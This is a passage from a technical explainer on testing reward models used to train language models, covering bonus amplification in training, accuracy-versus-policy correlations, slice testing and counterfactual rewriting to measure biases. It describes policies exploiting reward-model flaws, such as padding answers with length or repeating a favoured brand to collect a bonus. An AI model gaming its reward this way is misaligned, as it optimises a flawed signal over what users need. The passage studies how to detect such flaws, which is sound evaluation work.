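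*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that rare attributes are slow to spread even without sampling error. It proves that, for any fixed length of training, two reward functions produce nearly the same policy if they differ only on answers whose starting probability is below a threshold. This threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the guarantee soon becomes weak. The proof also covers only a simplified policy with a single prompt and no KL penalty. Still, it suggests that real training is least likely to match the top row of the KL table, where an attribute starts in one answer per thousand.

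The paper identifies another way training can miss the optimum. If the policy already writes a mediocre answer often, training can shift probability to it from a better but rarer one, and progress can then stall for an arbitrarily long time. A bonus for a common kind of mediocre answer can therefore slow a policy's improvement even if the best answer still has the highest reward.

#### Small differences that the algorithm scales up

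Group relative policy optimization normalizes the scores within each group of answers. Suppose eight answers would all score 2.0, but one gets a bonus of $b$. Its normalized score is then $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$, whether $b$ is 0.3 or 0.003, because the standard deviation is also proportional to $b$. Scores rarely tie exactly, but the result holds approximately whenever the bonus is large compared with the other differences in the group. On prompts where the policy's answers are all about equally good, a trivial preference in the reward model therefore affects training about as much as a strong one.

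The KL penalty may do little to counter this, because current recipes often make it very weak. Wang and colleagues removed it from their main runs. Without it, the optimal policy gives only the highest-scoring answers, so any positive bonus decides between otherwise equal answers. Some of their earlier runs used a coefficient of 0.001, at which a bonus of 0.01 would multiply the habit's odds by $e^{10}$ at the optimum. The number of training steps then limits the habit much more than the penalty does.

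#### Effects on other prompts

The formula treats each prompt separately, so it predicts that a bonus applied only to shopping prompts would leave responses on every other topic unchanged. A real policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so a habit learned on some can spread to others, as "goblin" did beyond the personality whose reward had encouraged it. After training, the habit can therefore be less common than predicted on the affected prompts and more common than predicted everywhere else.

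### Accuracy and best-of-n results

If accuracy reliably predicted how well a trained policy performs, developers could worry less about bonuses that leave accuracy unchanged. The evidence that accuracy predicts performance is strongest for best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had a policy generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, and used 113 reward models to select among them. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average result of the answers selected with it was 0.87. Scores in the Factuality domain were the best predictor, and scores in Math were especially informative about mathematics and coding. The benchmark is therefore useful for choosing among very different reward models.

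*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* studied the question with simulated preferences, using ten reward models trained on data with different shares of randomly reversed labels. Each model served in turn as the "true" reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement in the "true" reward a policy achieved when it optimized the substitute.

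With best-of-n sampling at $n$ = 1,280, accuracy and improvement had a rank correlation of 0.75. In four of the five categories tested, a reward model's accuracy in a category correlated most strongly with results in that same category. For example, the correlation was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.72 for code.

Randomly reversed labels are a favourable case for accuracy, because they do broad damage that almost any test pairs will reveal. Under simple assumptions, accuracy even determines how much of a gain in reward is real. If each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma$, then

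$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{real share of a gain} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

At 75% accuracy, half of any increase in reward is an increase in quality. At 90% accuracy, the share is also about 90%.

Unlike independent noise, a bonus for an attribute produces an error with the same sign every time the attribute appears, so a policy can keep collecting the bonus by repeating the attribute. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found combinations that departed from the predicted relationship even when labels were reversed at random. As optimization grew stronger, the true reward barely fell for some combinations but declined noticeably for others of similar accuracy.

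The paper also compares two other sets of reward models. Those in the first set came from language models of different sizes, and those in the second had the same starting model but were trained on different amounts of the data. The correlation with best-of-n results was much lower in the second set, perhaps because those reward models were so similar in accuracy. A developer who retrains a reward model on a somewhat larger dataset and gets almost the same score is in the same situation.

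### Accuracy and reinforcement learning results

When the same ten reward models were used to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, the rank correlation fell to 0.61. The match between categories also disappeared. Results on mathematics had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy on mathematics and 0.31 with accuracy on safety. The paper suggests that different types of prompts influence one another during PPO. If so, a developer who sees accuracy fall in one category can't assume that the policy will get worse in that category and nowhere else.

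These correlations are uncertain. The main experiment, which used no KL penalty, gave a correlation of 0.61. In an appendix experiment that varied the penalty with the same reward models, the correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.67 at a penalty of 0.05, and 0.63 at 0.1.

Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores mostly separate bad reward models from adequate ones. They trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with very low RewardBench 2 scores produced worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies that were about equally good, near the 60.3 of a comparable policy trained directly on preference pairs. The exceptions were reward models that had a different starting model from the policy or were trained on different prompts, which is why Malik and colleagues call accuracy necessary but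 not sufficient.

#### How far apart the scores are

Razin and colleagues offer one explanation for why accuracy matters less in reinforcement learning. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores for the policy's own answers to a prompt. If the variance is low, changing the policy slightly barely changes its average reward, so the gradient used in training is small. They prove that, as the variance falls, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of $-1/3$. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is therefore ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

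To test this, they took a trusted reward model as the true reward and shrank the differences between its scores without changing their order. This produced a reward model with 100% accuracy and low variance. They compared it with five ordinary reward models, which were 63 to 76% accurate on existing answers and 59 to 66% accurate on the policy's own answers. Over six passes through the data, the perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones.

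After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on existing answers. The negative correlation partly reflects including a model designed to be perfectly accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy also becomes more important with longer training, because an inaccurate reward eventually stops helping and can make the policy worse. In best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the scores matters, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

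The training algorithm in this experiment did not divide scores by their standard deviation. Doing so would cancel a uniform shrinking of the scores for a prompt, so the slowdown may be smaller with algorithms that include this step.

Reward variance also shows how a bonus can dominate the training signal. If a share $p$ of answers has an attribute unrelated to the rest of the reward, a bonus of $b$ for that attribute adds $b^2 p(1-p)$ to the variance. A bonus of 0.3 for an attribute in half the answers contributes a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.085 for the old scores of the three kettle answers. With numbers like these, most of what the policy learns from the prompt would be about the brand.

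#### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. Both are language models that write an explanation before choosing the better of two answers. The researchers used each to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, one policy kept improving while the other collapsed.

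To find out why, they had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, compare the judge's explanations with reference explanations. A choice counted as spuriously correct if the judge picked the right answer but missed the reason it was better, for example by praising its bullet points when its real merit was empathy.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
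| Accuracy on PPE human preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Spuriously correct on HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Spuriously correct on RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Spuriously correct on PPE human preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |
| Policy trained with it | Improved | Collapsed |

The policy that collapsed was trained with the judge that gave more spurious reasons for its choices. This fits how a bonus works, since a judge that rewards bullet points will pick the better answer as long as that answer has them, but will make mistakes once a policy adds them to everything. However, the two judges differ in many other ways, and the reasons a judge gives may not be what caused its choices.

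In the same paper, Lai and colleagues also tested a change closer to an ordinary update. They trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to pick the answer labelled better, which raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%. The policy trained with this judge averaged 57.6 on eight tests, slightly below the 58.1 of a policy trained with the original judge. When they also required the judge's explanation to match the reference, accuracy was 89.8% and the policy averaged 59.7.

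Across all the judges used for training, the correlation between judge accuracy and policy results was only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. It rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a choice counted as correct only if the explanation was also sound. These correlations are uncertain because they come from a handful of judges whose accuracy covered a narrow range, and one collapsed policy can change them a lot. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations that it later used to grade the judges.

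#### A length bonus at Nvidia

Wang and colleagues report a similar result with reward models that output a single number. They trained four of them, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and used each to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The reward models' RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0 for the smallest to 95.2 for the largest. The largest also produced the best policy on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, when the scoring controlled for style, and a policy about 3 points better on a mathematics competition.

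Policies trained with the smallest reward model raised their reward by writing longer answers, a problem not visible in the model's score of 92.0. Their Arena-Hard results were noticeably better without style control than with it. With the largest reward model, answer length stayed much more stable. Adding a KL penalty, bounding the rewards and averaging the loss differently extended stable training with the smallest model from 350 steps to 950.

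Wang and colleagues conclude that a reward model with a low RewardBench score usually produces a poorly aligned policy, but that the highest-scoring model doesn't necessarily produce the best one. They add that reinforcement learning itself introduces variation. They also found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made policy training unstable or caused it to collapse.

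#### Policy quality is also an average

Nearly all of these studies measure the trained policy's average result, and accuracy is likewise an average for the reward model. Even a perfect correlation between the two averages would therefore be of little use for detecting a narrow shift. A policy that names Tavrell in 95.5% of its answers about kettles could still solve the same mathematics problems and pass the same coding tests as before.

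## Testing by slice

Shopping prompts have little weight in either average, so the direct remedy is to score them separately. A slice is a set of test pairs that share a property, such as a prompt in Welsh or a list in the worse answer. Once a developer has labelled the pairs by property, they can calculate the accuracy on each slice from existing scores. Most of the work is collecting enough pairs for each slice.

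### Ways to divide the pairs

| Basis | Example of a slice | How to label the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt topic | Questions about tenancy law | A language model classifies each prompt |
| Language | Prompts in Welsh | A language-detection program |
| User group | Pairs that beginners judged | Records of who wrote the prompt or chose the answer |
| Risk area | Self-harm, privacy | A language model, with people checking a sample |
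| Answer attribute | Only the worse answer has a list | A program or language model reads both answers |
| Combination | A shopping prompt where only the worse answer names Tavrell | Keep the pairs that have every label |

Errors in these labels weaken the test. If half of the pairs labelled "shopping" are about something else, an 80-point drop on real shopping prompts will look like a 40-point drop.

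Testing by user group needs extra care because groups can disagree about which answer is better. To find out whether a reward model suits beginners, a developer needs beginners' own judgements, since a majority of all labellers might prefer a different answer.

### Which answer has the attribute

Only pairs in which exactly one answer names Tavrell can reveal the bonus. A developer can find them by computing $a(y^+) - a(y^-)$, which is +1 if only the better answer names Tavrell, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 otherwise. The topic of the prompt isn't enough to identify them.

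Suppose a test set has 400 shopping pairs and about 11% of the answers name Tavrell. Then about 80 of the pairs have exactly one answer that names it.

| Which answer names Tavrell | Pairs | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the better one | 40 | 36 (90%) | 39 (97.5%) |
| Only the worse one | 40 | 36 (90%) | 24 (60%) |
| Both or neither | 320 | 288 (90%) | 288 (90%) |
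| All shopping pairs | 400 | 360 (90%) | 351 (87.8%) |

Accuracy on the whole topic falls by 2.25 points. If retraining also flips ten of the other 320 pairs in each direction, McNemar's $z$ for the topic is about 1.5, which could easily arise by chance. In the slice where only the worse answer names the brand, there are 12 losses and no gains, and $z$ is 3.5.

The direction of the changes also helps identify their cause. If the new version had become worse at judging appliances, accuracy would have fallen in both of the first two rows. A bonus raises accuracy in one row and lowers it in the other, and a penalty does the reverse. The easy and hard comparisons in *RM-Bench* divide pairs in the same way for style.

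Topic labels are still useful for separating Tavrell pairs about shopping from pairs where the brand earns no bonus, and they can reveal a shift within a topic that no single attribute explains. But neither topic labels nor attribute labels prove what caused a change, since answers that name Tavrell may also be longer or more confidently worded. Separating those causes requires paired tests that change one attribute at a time.

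### Two numbers to report beside the mean

For slices numbered by $k$, a developer can report the accuracy of the worst slice and the change in each slice between versions:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_k \mathrm{Acc}_k(r_1), \qquad \Delta_k = \mathrm{Acc}_k(r_1) - \mathrm{Acc}_k(r_0).$$

Worst-slice accuracy and the change in each slice's accuracy between versions cannot replace each other. The main Skywork-Reward-V2 model's lowest domain score in RewardBench 2 is 66.2, for precise instruction following. If an update lowered its Focus score from 98.4 to 70, worst-slice accuracy would still be 66.2, and only the change of −28.4 would show the problem. But a slice that scores 55% in both versions has a change of zero, so its poor accuracy shows only in the worst-slice figure.

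Measured worst-slice accuracy also tends to be lower than the slice's true accuracy. With 100 slices of 50 pairs each, all with a true accuracy of 90%, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 78% by chance. A report of worst-slice accuracy should therefore include the slice's size and a confidence interval.

In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) describe a pass-or-fail rule for software built on language models. A new version fails if its performance on any slice falls below a threshold, such as the previous version's result. They argue that a single failed case tells developers too little, while overall performance is too coarse to show which behaviours changed. If the threshold were the previous version's exact score, this rule would reject nearly every new reward model, because scores on some slices always drop by chance.

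### How the method developed

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87, meaning it had an 87% chance of scoring a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. AUC is therefore a kind of pairwise accuracy.

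A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Treated patients made up 80% of the cases, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on them, even though the untreated cases are the ones that can be fatal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification: the data contain important subsets that nobody has labelled.

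*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports both average accuracy and accuracy in the group where the model did worst. Each group combines an attribute with the correct label, much as the Tavrell table combines the brand with the preference label. In one task, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds in the training photos appeared against water. Accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group. The figures were 94.8% and 41.1% for hair colour in photos of celebrities, and 82.5% and 65.7% for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

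Another result from the bird task is even closer to the problem of comparing versions. With a strong penalty on large weights, average accuracy was 95.7% for ordinary training and 96.6% for training that minimized the worst group's loss, but accuracy on the worst group was 21.3% and 84.6%, respectively.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method for testing language software. Testers write cases for each ability, such as handling negation or the order of events, rather than relying on a test set to include them. They organize this work with a grid of abilities and types of test. Two models that detect duplicate questions had benchmark accuracies of 91.1% and 91.3%. When given pairs of questions that differed only in whether they asked about someone's life before or after a change such as "becoming an agent", one model failed every test and the other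 failed none. In a user study, people who had CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

#### Automatic slice discovery

Slice-discovery programs search for groups of errors that nobody has named. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) turns each input into a list of numbers that represents its content, groups inputs with similar content and errors, and generates a description of each group. The researchers tested it on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known weak slice, using photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. *Domino* found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It missed the rest even though the weaknesses were large. For the models that the researchers trained, accuracy on a weak slice had to be at least 10 percentage points lower than elsewhere.

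More recent work covers language models. *EvalTree* (2025) arranges a benchmark's questions in a tree of abilities and identifies the branches where performance is statistically low. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for fine-grained differences between two language models, which is closer to what a developer comparing reward models needs. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, reduce annotation work by choosing which errors to show an annotator. Their best methods performed well on several slices of a toxic comment detection task with only 2 to 10% of the available labels for slice membership.

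A developer could adapt such methods to two reward models by treating every preference pair that the first model ranks correctly and the second ranks incorrectly as an error. It is unclear how well this would work, because the program would have to group pairs by how their two answers differ. If it grouped them by subject, it would put all the kettle questions together, whichever answer names the brand.

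### What finer benchmarks reveal

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) divides more than 18,000 pairs into 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. The leading models' accuracy was fairly consistent across the helpfulness tasks but varied widely across the risk areas. In sex-related scenarios, some scored above 70% and others below chance. All were weak on privacy and intellectual property.

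Zhou and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.57 between the top ten models' rankings on helpfulness and on harmlessness, which they interpret as a trade-off. If those ten are the highest scorers overall, the selection could produce this negative correlation, because a model that is weak on one goal must be strong on the other to make the list. Across all 19 models on the leaderboard, models that do better on one goal tend to do better on the other.

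#### Answers that suit one request and not another

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model adjusts to the style a user asks for. Each of its 1,097 cases has four answers in different styles and, for each answer, a prompt that it suits best. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants the precise legal meaning, while a chatty explanation suits a community workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ignored the prompt would always rank the four answers the same way, so it would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and pick the best of the four 25% of the time.

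The best pairwise accuracy among 24 reward models was 69.97%, and no model picked the best of four answers more than 49.27% of the time. The main Skywork-Reward-V2 model did so 46.6% of the time. Results also varied by domain. The most accurate model, a Qwen3-based model from the same series, scored 73.2% on safety prompts and 65.9% on reasoning prompts.

Zhou and Li also worded each request in three ways and checked whether the ranking of the four answers stayed the same. It did 57.95% of the time for the Qwen3-based Skywork model, but only 16.34% of the time for Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose model they asked to rank the answers. The two models' pairwise accuracy was almost identical, at 69.97% and 69.77%. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers in *RMGAP*, and people checked a 20% sample, so the figures may not hold for real users' requests.

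#### Individual users

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which one answer meets a particular user's needs and the other is meant to neglect them. The highest accuracy in any of the three domains was 75.94%.

| Reward model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle and personal development | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
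| InternLM2, 7 billion parameters | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama, 8 billion | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama, 1 billion | 62.1% | 70.8% | 67.9% |

The larger Skywork model is about 1.4 points more accurate than the smaller one across all pairs, but it is 4.6 points more accurate in arts and 3.7 points less accurate in lifestyle. With 767 to 1,074 pairs per domain, each accuracy is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the reversal in lifestyle could be due to chance.

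The models in this table did not have the user's history, so they could only succeed where a user's needs overlapped with what most people want. Part of their accuracy may also come from judging general quality, which differs slightly between the two answers. Human raters gave the better answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the worse ones 4.3 to 4.6. Because each user has only one question, the benchmark can't show whether a model serves a particular person badly.

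#### Dimensions of preference

*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduced *MRMBench*, which covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers freeze a reward model and train a small classifier to use the model's internal representation of an answer to predict, for example, whether the answer is harmful. They don't measure pairwise accuracy.

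No model ranked high on all six dimensions. On the easier version, FsfairX and RM-Mistral averaged 76.4% and 76.2%, but FsfairX scored 83.2% on harmlessness and RM-Mistral 67.3%. The complexity scores are less informative because at least five models got exactly 90.9%, which may mean that their classifiers always predicted the more common label.

This method can also miss a change in the reward. A reward model can represent how wordy an answer is without rewarding wordiness. If retraining altered only the final layer, which turns the representation into a score, the reward for wordiness could change while the *MRMBench* result stayed the same.

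### How many pairs a slice needs

Halving the standard error of a slice's measured accuracy takes four times as many pairs. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points for a slice of 50 pairs and 2.1 for a slice of 200.

Comparing two versions on the same pairs is more precise, but very small slices can still reveal only large changes. If losses and gains are equally likely, five disagreements will all go the same way 6.3% of the time, and six will do so 3.1% of the time. Significance at the 5% level therefore requires at least six losses, which is a fall of 12 points in a slice of 50 pairs.

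For larger slices, the number of pairs that gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of $\Delta$ is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + 0.84)^2\,(d - \Delta^2)}{\Delta^2},$$

where $d$ is the share of pairs that flip in either direction and $z_\alpha$ is the significance threshold, 1.96 for a single test at the 5% level. The table assumes that retraining flips 3% of pairs each way for unrelated reasons, as in the earlier example with 60 flips in each direction. The last column uses the stricter threshold that a developer might apply when testing 100 slices.

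| True fall in the slice | Pairs needed to test one slice | Pairs needed per slice to test 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 45 | 105 |
| 10 points | 120 | 280 |
| 5 points | 340 | 800 |
| 2 points | 1,600 | 3,700 |

A slice of 200 pairs is enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but will often miss a fall of 5 points. Comparing average margins within the slice may take fewer pairs.

### Controlling false alarms

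A developer who tests 100 unchanged slices at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.4%.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 100 slices, a level of 0.05 becomes 0.0005. A slice of 50 pairs would then need at least twelve losses to show a significant drop, which is a fall of 24 percentage points if there are no gains.

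Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a less strict method in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false alarms among the slices that a developer reports. The developer sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, chooses a limit $q$, and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q.$$

The developer reports the slices with the $k$ smallest p-values. With 100 slices and a limit of 10%, the thresholds are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0008, 0.0025, 0.012 and 0.03, and no larger one meets its threshold. The developer then reports three slices, whereas the Bonferroni correction would leave only one. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of related ones, but it may not hold for slices that overlap heavily.

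*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) compares the older Benjamini–Hochberg method with a new one, JANUS. JANUS shuffles the slice labels at random to see how large a difference chance can produce, then checks any promising slice on separate data. In an audit of 160 questions, both methods found the same six patterns. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, and applied the separate check to both methods, JANUS still reported a pattern in 2.6 to 8.5% of trials, compared with 1.4 to 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg. On this evidence, Benjamini–Hochberg is the better default.

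Their simulations also show that a small audit can reliably detect only large differences. With 55 to 80 cases in each half of the data, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to detect it 80% of the time. These tests compare different questions inside and outside a slice, so comparing two reward models on the same pairs should be more sensitive.

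### Which slices to test first

When slices are combined, a test set soon has too few pairs for each combination. Twenty topics, ten languages and five user groups make 1,000 combinations, so a benchmark of 2,000 pairs averages two per combination. Collecting 200 for each would take 200,000 pairs. If each combination is also tested for a bonus and for a penalty on each of ten attributes, there are 20,000 possible tests.

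It is sensible to test single properties first and add combinations only where there is a reason to test them. Heavy traffic is one reason, since a shift there affects the most people. But ranking slices by traffic alone would have put ChatGPT's Nerdy personality near the bottom, because it accounted for only 2.5% of responses. A rare slice can also be worth testing if a shift there could cause harm, as with the untreated patients in the X-ray study.

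The most specific clues about which slices to test come from what changed between versions. OpenAI had created a reward specifically for the Nerdy personality, so a review of recent changes would have put that slice near the top of the list. With new preference data, a developer can measure how often each attribute appears only in the preferred answer, compare the results with the old data, and test the attributes whose frequency changed most. A new base model can bring its own preferences, so it requires a wider search.

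Muse and colleagues automate part of this choice. Their program runs a few representative cases from each slice on the new version of the software, uses records of its behaviour to predict which slices have become worse, and ranks them for full testing. On software-repair tasks, this ranking was better than a random order at identifying the affected slices. Scoring an answer with a reward model takes much less compute than having an agent repair software, so for reward models a ranking would mainly help developers decide where to collect more pairs.

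The developer should choose the priority slices before looking at the results and test them separately as a small group. A wider search can then use the false discovery limit, and the developer can use fresh pairs to confirm whatever it finds.

### What slicing can't find

Testing by slice can reveal a shift only if the labels describe it and the test set contains examples of it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a list of subsets is limited by its author's understanding, and that new treatments or diseases can make it obsolete. Similarly, nobody at OpenAI would have had a slice for creature words before a researcher noticed goblins in the model's output.

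*Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, notes that important failures still don't always match the information developers have on record. Programs that search for slices also have limits. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which explains groups of errors in terms of named concepts, needs complete and accurate concept labels. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that neural networks learn to ignore irrelevant variation, so grouping cases by a network's internal representation may not separate those that differ only in the cause of the failure. Similarly, a program that represents answers by their meaning might not separate answers that mention a Tavrell kettle from those that mention another kettle.

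Slicing also cannot reveal the Tavrell bonus if too few pairs mention the brand only in the worse answer. At the rates in the original example, only about one pair in 2,100 does, so collecting 200 of them by random sampling would take about 420,000 pairs. A developer would have to search for such pairs or write them, and would need to suspect a Tavrell bonus before doing either.

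## Changing one attribute at a time

A developer who suspects a bonus for Tavrell can take an answer about kettles, write one version that names Tavrell and one that doesn't, and score both. The average difference in score over many such counterfactual pairs estimates the bonus, so the developer doesn't have to search for preference pairs that happen to reveal it.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, call this average the bias strength. For $n$ pairs, where $y_i^{1}$ has the attribute and $y_i^{0}$ lacks it, the estimate is

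$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,r(x_i, y_i^{1}) - r(x_i, y_i^{0})\,\big].$$

The developer can do this calculation without preference labels, because it only requires knowing which version has the attribute. The calculation also uses the size of each margin, which doesn't affect accuracy.

### A test with 100 pairs

Suppose the Tavrell bonus has grown. The developer makes 100 pairs for shopping prompts and finds a mean difference of 2.0. The differences have a standard deviation of 3.0, partly because the brand fits some answers better than others. The standard error is $3.0/\sqrt{100} = 0.3$, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.6, and chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 2.0 gives the Tavrell version an 88% chance of being preferred.

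With the original bonus of 0.3 and the same spread, the standard error would be as large as the bonus. The developer would then need about 780 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the bonus. Cleaner edits require fewer pairs. If a program only swaps one brand name for another and the standard deviation falls to 1.0, about 90 pairs are enough.

To look for a shift, the developer scores the same pairs with the old version of the reward model and subtracts its mean difference from the new version's. If the old version's mean difference was 0.1, the bonus has grown by 1.9. The subtraction also removes any side effect of the editing that both versions reward equally.

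The prompts have to match the suspected shift. If a bonus of 2.0 applies only to shopping prompts and these make up 1% of the test, the average bonus across the test will be only 0.02. Wang and colleagues found that the main Skywork-Reward-V2 model strongly favoured lists on 64 requests for how-to guides, but not on 512 prompts from a broad mixture.

They also measured a preference about as large as the one in the example. They used language models to add false but plausible details to answers about made-up events. The Skywork model's bias strength for these details was 2.52 ± 0.51, but the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version with the false details only 15.6% of the time.

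### When rewriting changes something else

Many attributes are too complicated for a program to swap, so researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite the answer. The rewrite may also fix a typo or make the tone warmer, and the score reflects those changes too.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a film review that starts with a vowel and is full of typos. It scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. The first two scores alone would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

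RATE therefore compares an answer rewritten twice with the same answer rewritten once. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ for a rewrite that adds the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ for one that removes it. If the original answer has the attribute, the difference is

$$r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

and if it lacks the attribute, the difference is

$$r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big).$$

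Both versions have now been through the rewriter, so its habit of fixing typos affects both scores and cancels out.

Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice works on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and their effect on the reward must add to the effects of everything else. The first assumption could easily fail for a brand. If the rewriter praises the kettle whenever it inserts "Tavrell" and deletes the praise whenever it removes the name, a second rewrite won't separate the effect of the name from that of the praise, but swapping only the name would.

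#### What RATE found

Reber and colleagues first tested RATE in cases where they knew roughly what the result should be. They added typos only to film reviews that start with a vowel. A review's first letter should have almost no effect on its reward. But as the typos became more frequent, both a plain comparison of average rewards and the single-rewrite method showed a growing penalty for an opening vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

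They then replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and made positive reviews increasingly likely to be long. The plain comparison gave a large estimated effect for length. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted as the correlation grew.

On leading reward models of the time, the plain comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. NCSOFT built one of these models to correct several biases in another, FsfairX. According to RATE, the length correction was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalize complexity. A developer who checked only the attribute they meant to correct would miss such a side effect.

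RATE can also give separate averages for answers that originally had the attribute and those without it, and the two can differ substantially. If few of a policy's answers name Tavrell, the average for answers without the brand is more relevant, because training would add the name to them.

The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60, which is about 24 cents per 100 reviews.

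### Checking the rewrites

Wang and colleagues used three language models from different companies to rewrite the answers, so that their results would depend less on any one model. They told each model to make minimal edits and keep the answer's length, style and tone. A bonus that appears with all three is unlikely to come from one model's quirks, though it could still come from a tendency they share.

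The researchers also checked that the rewriters had added the attribute. It was present in more than 90% of the rewritten answers for 16 of the 17 attributes, and in 77.3% for the other. To save money, they used the original answer as the version without the attribute, so their estimates include the effects of anything else the rewriters routinely change, which is the problem RATE tries to solve. For one attribute, a third of the original answers already had it, which makes its measured difference too small.

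Someone should also read a sample of the pairs. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes answered a question in the text instead of rewriting it. When they asked for a more negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, GPT-4o asked whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to prevent such results by checking that an attribute applies to an answer before editing it, then pointing the rewriter to the relevant passage.

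Language models can help check the pairs, but they miss some changes in meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), four models were 23 to 60 percentage points more likely to approve a meaning-changing edit when it was part of a broader rewrite. One model rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit, but approved it inside a rewrite and called it minor. Giving the models a checklist greatly reduced these errors.

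#### Control edits

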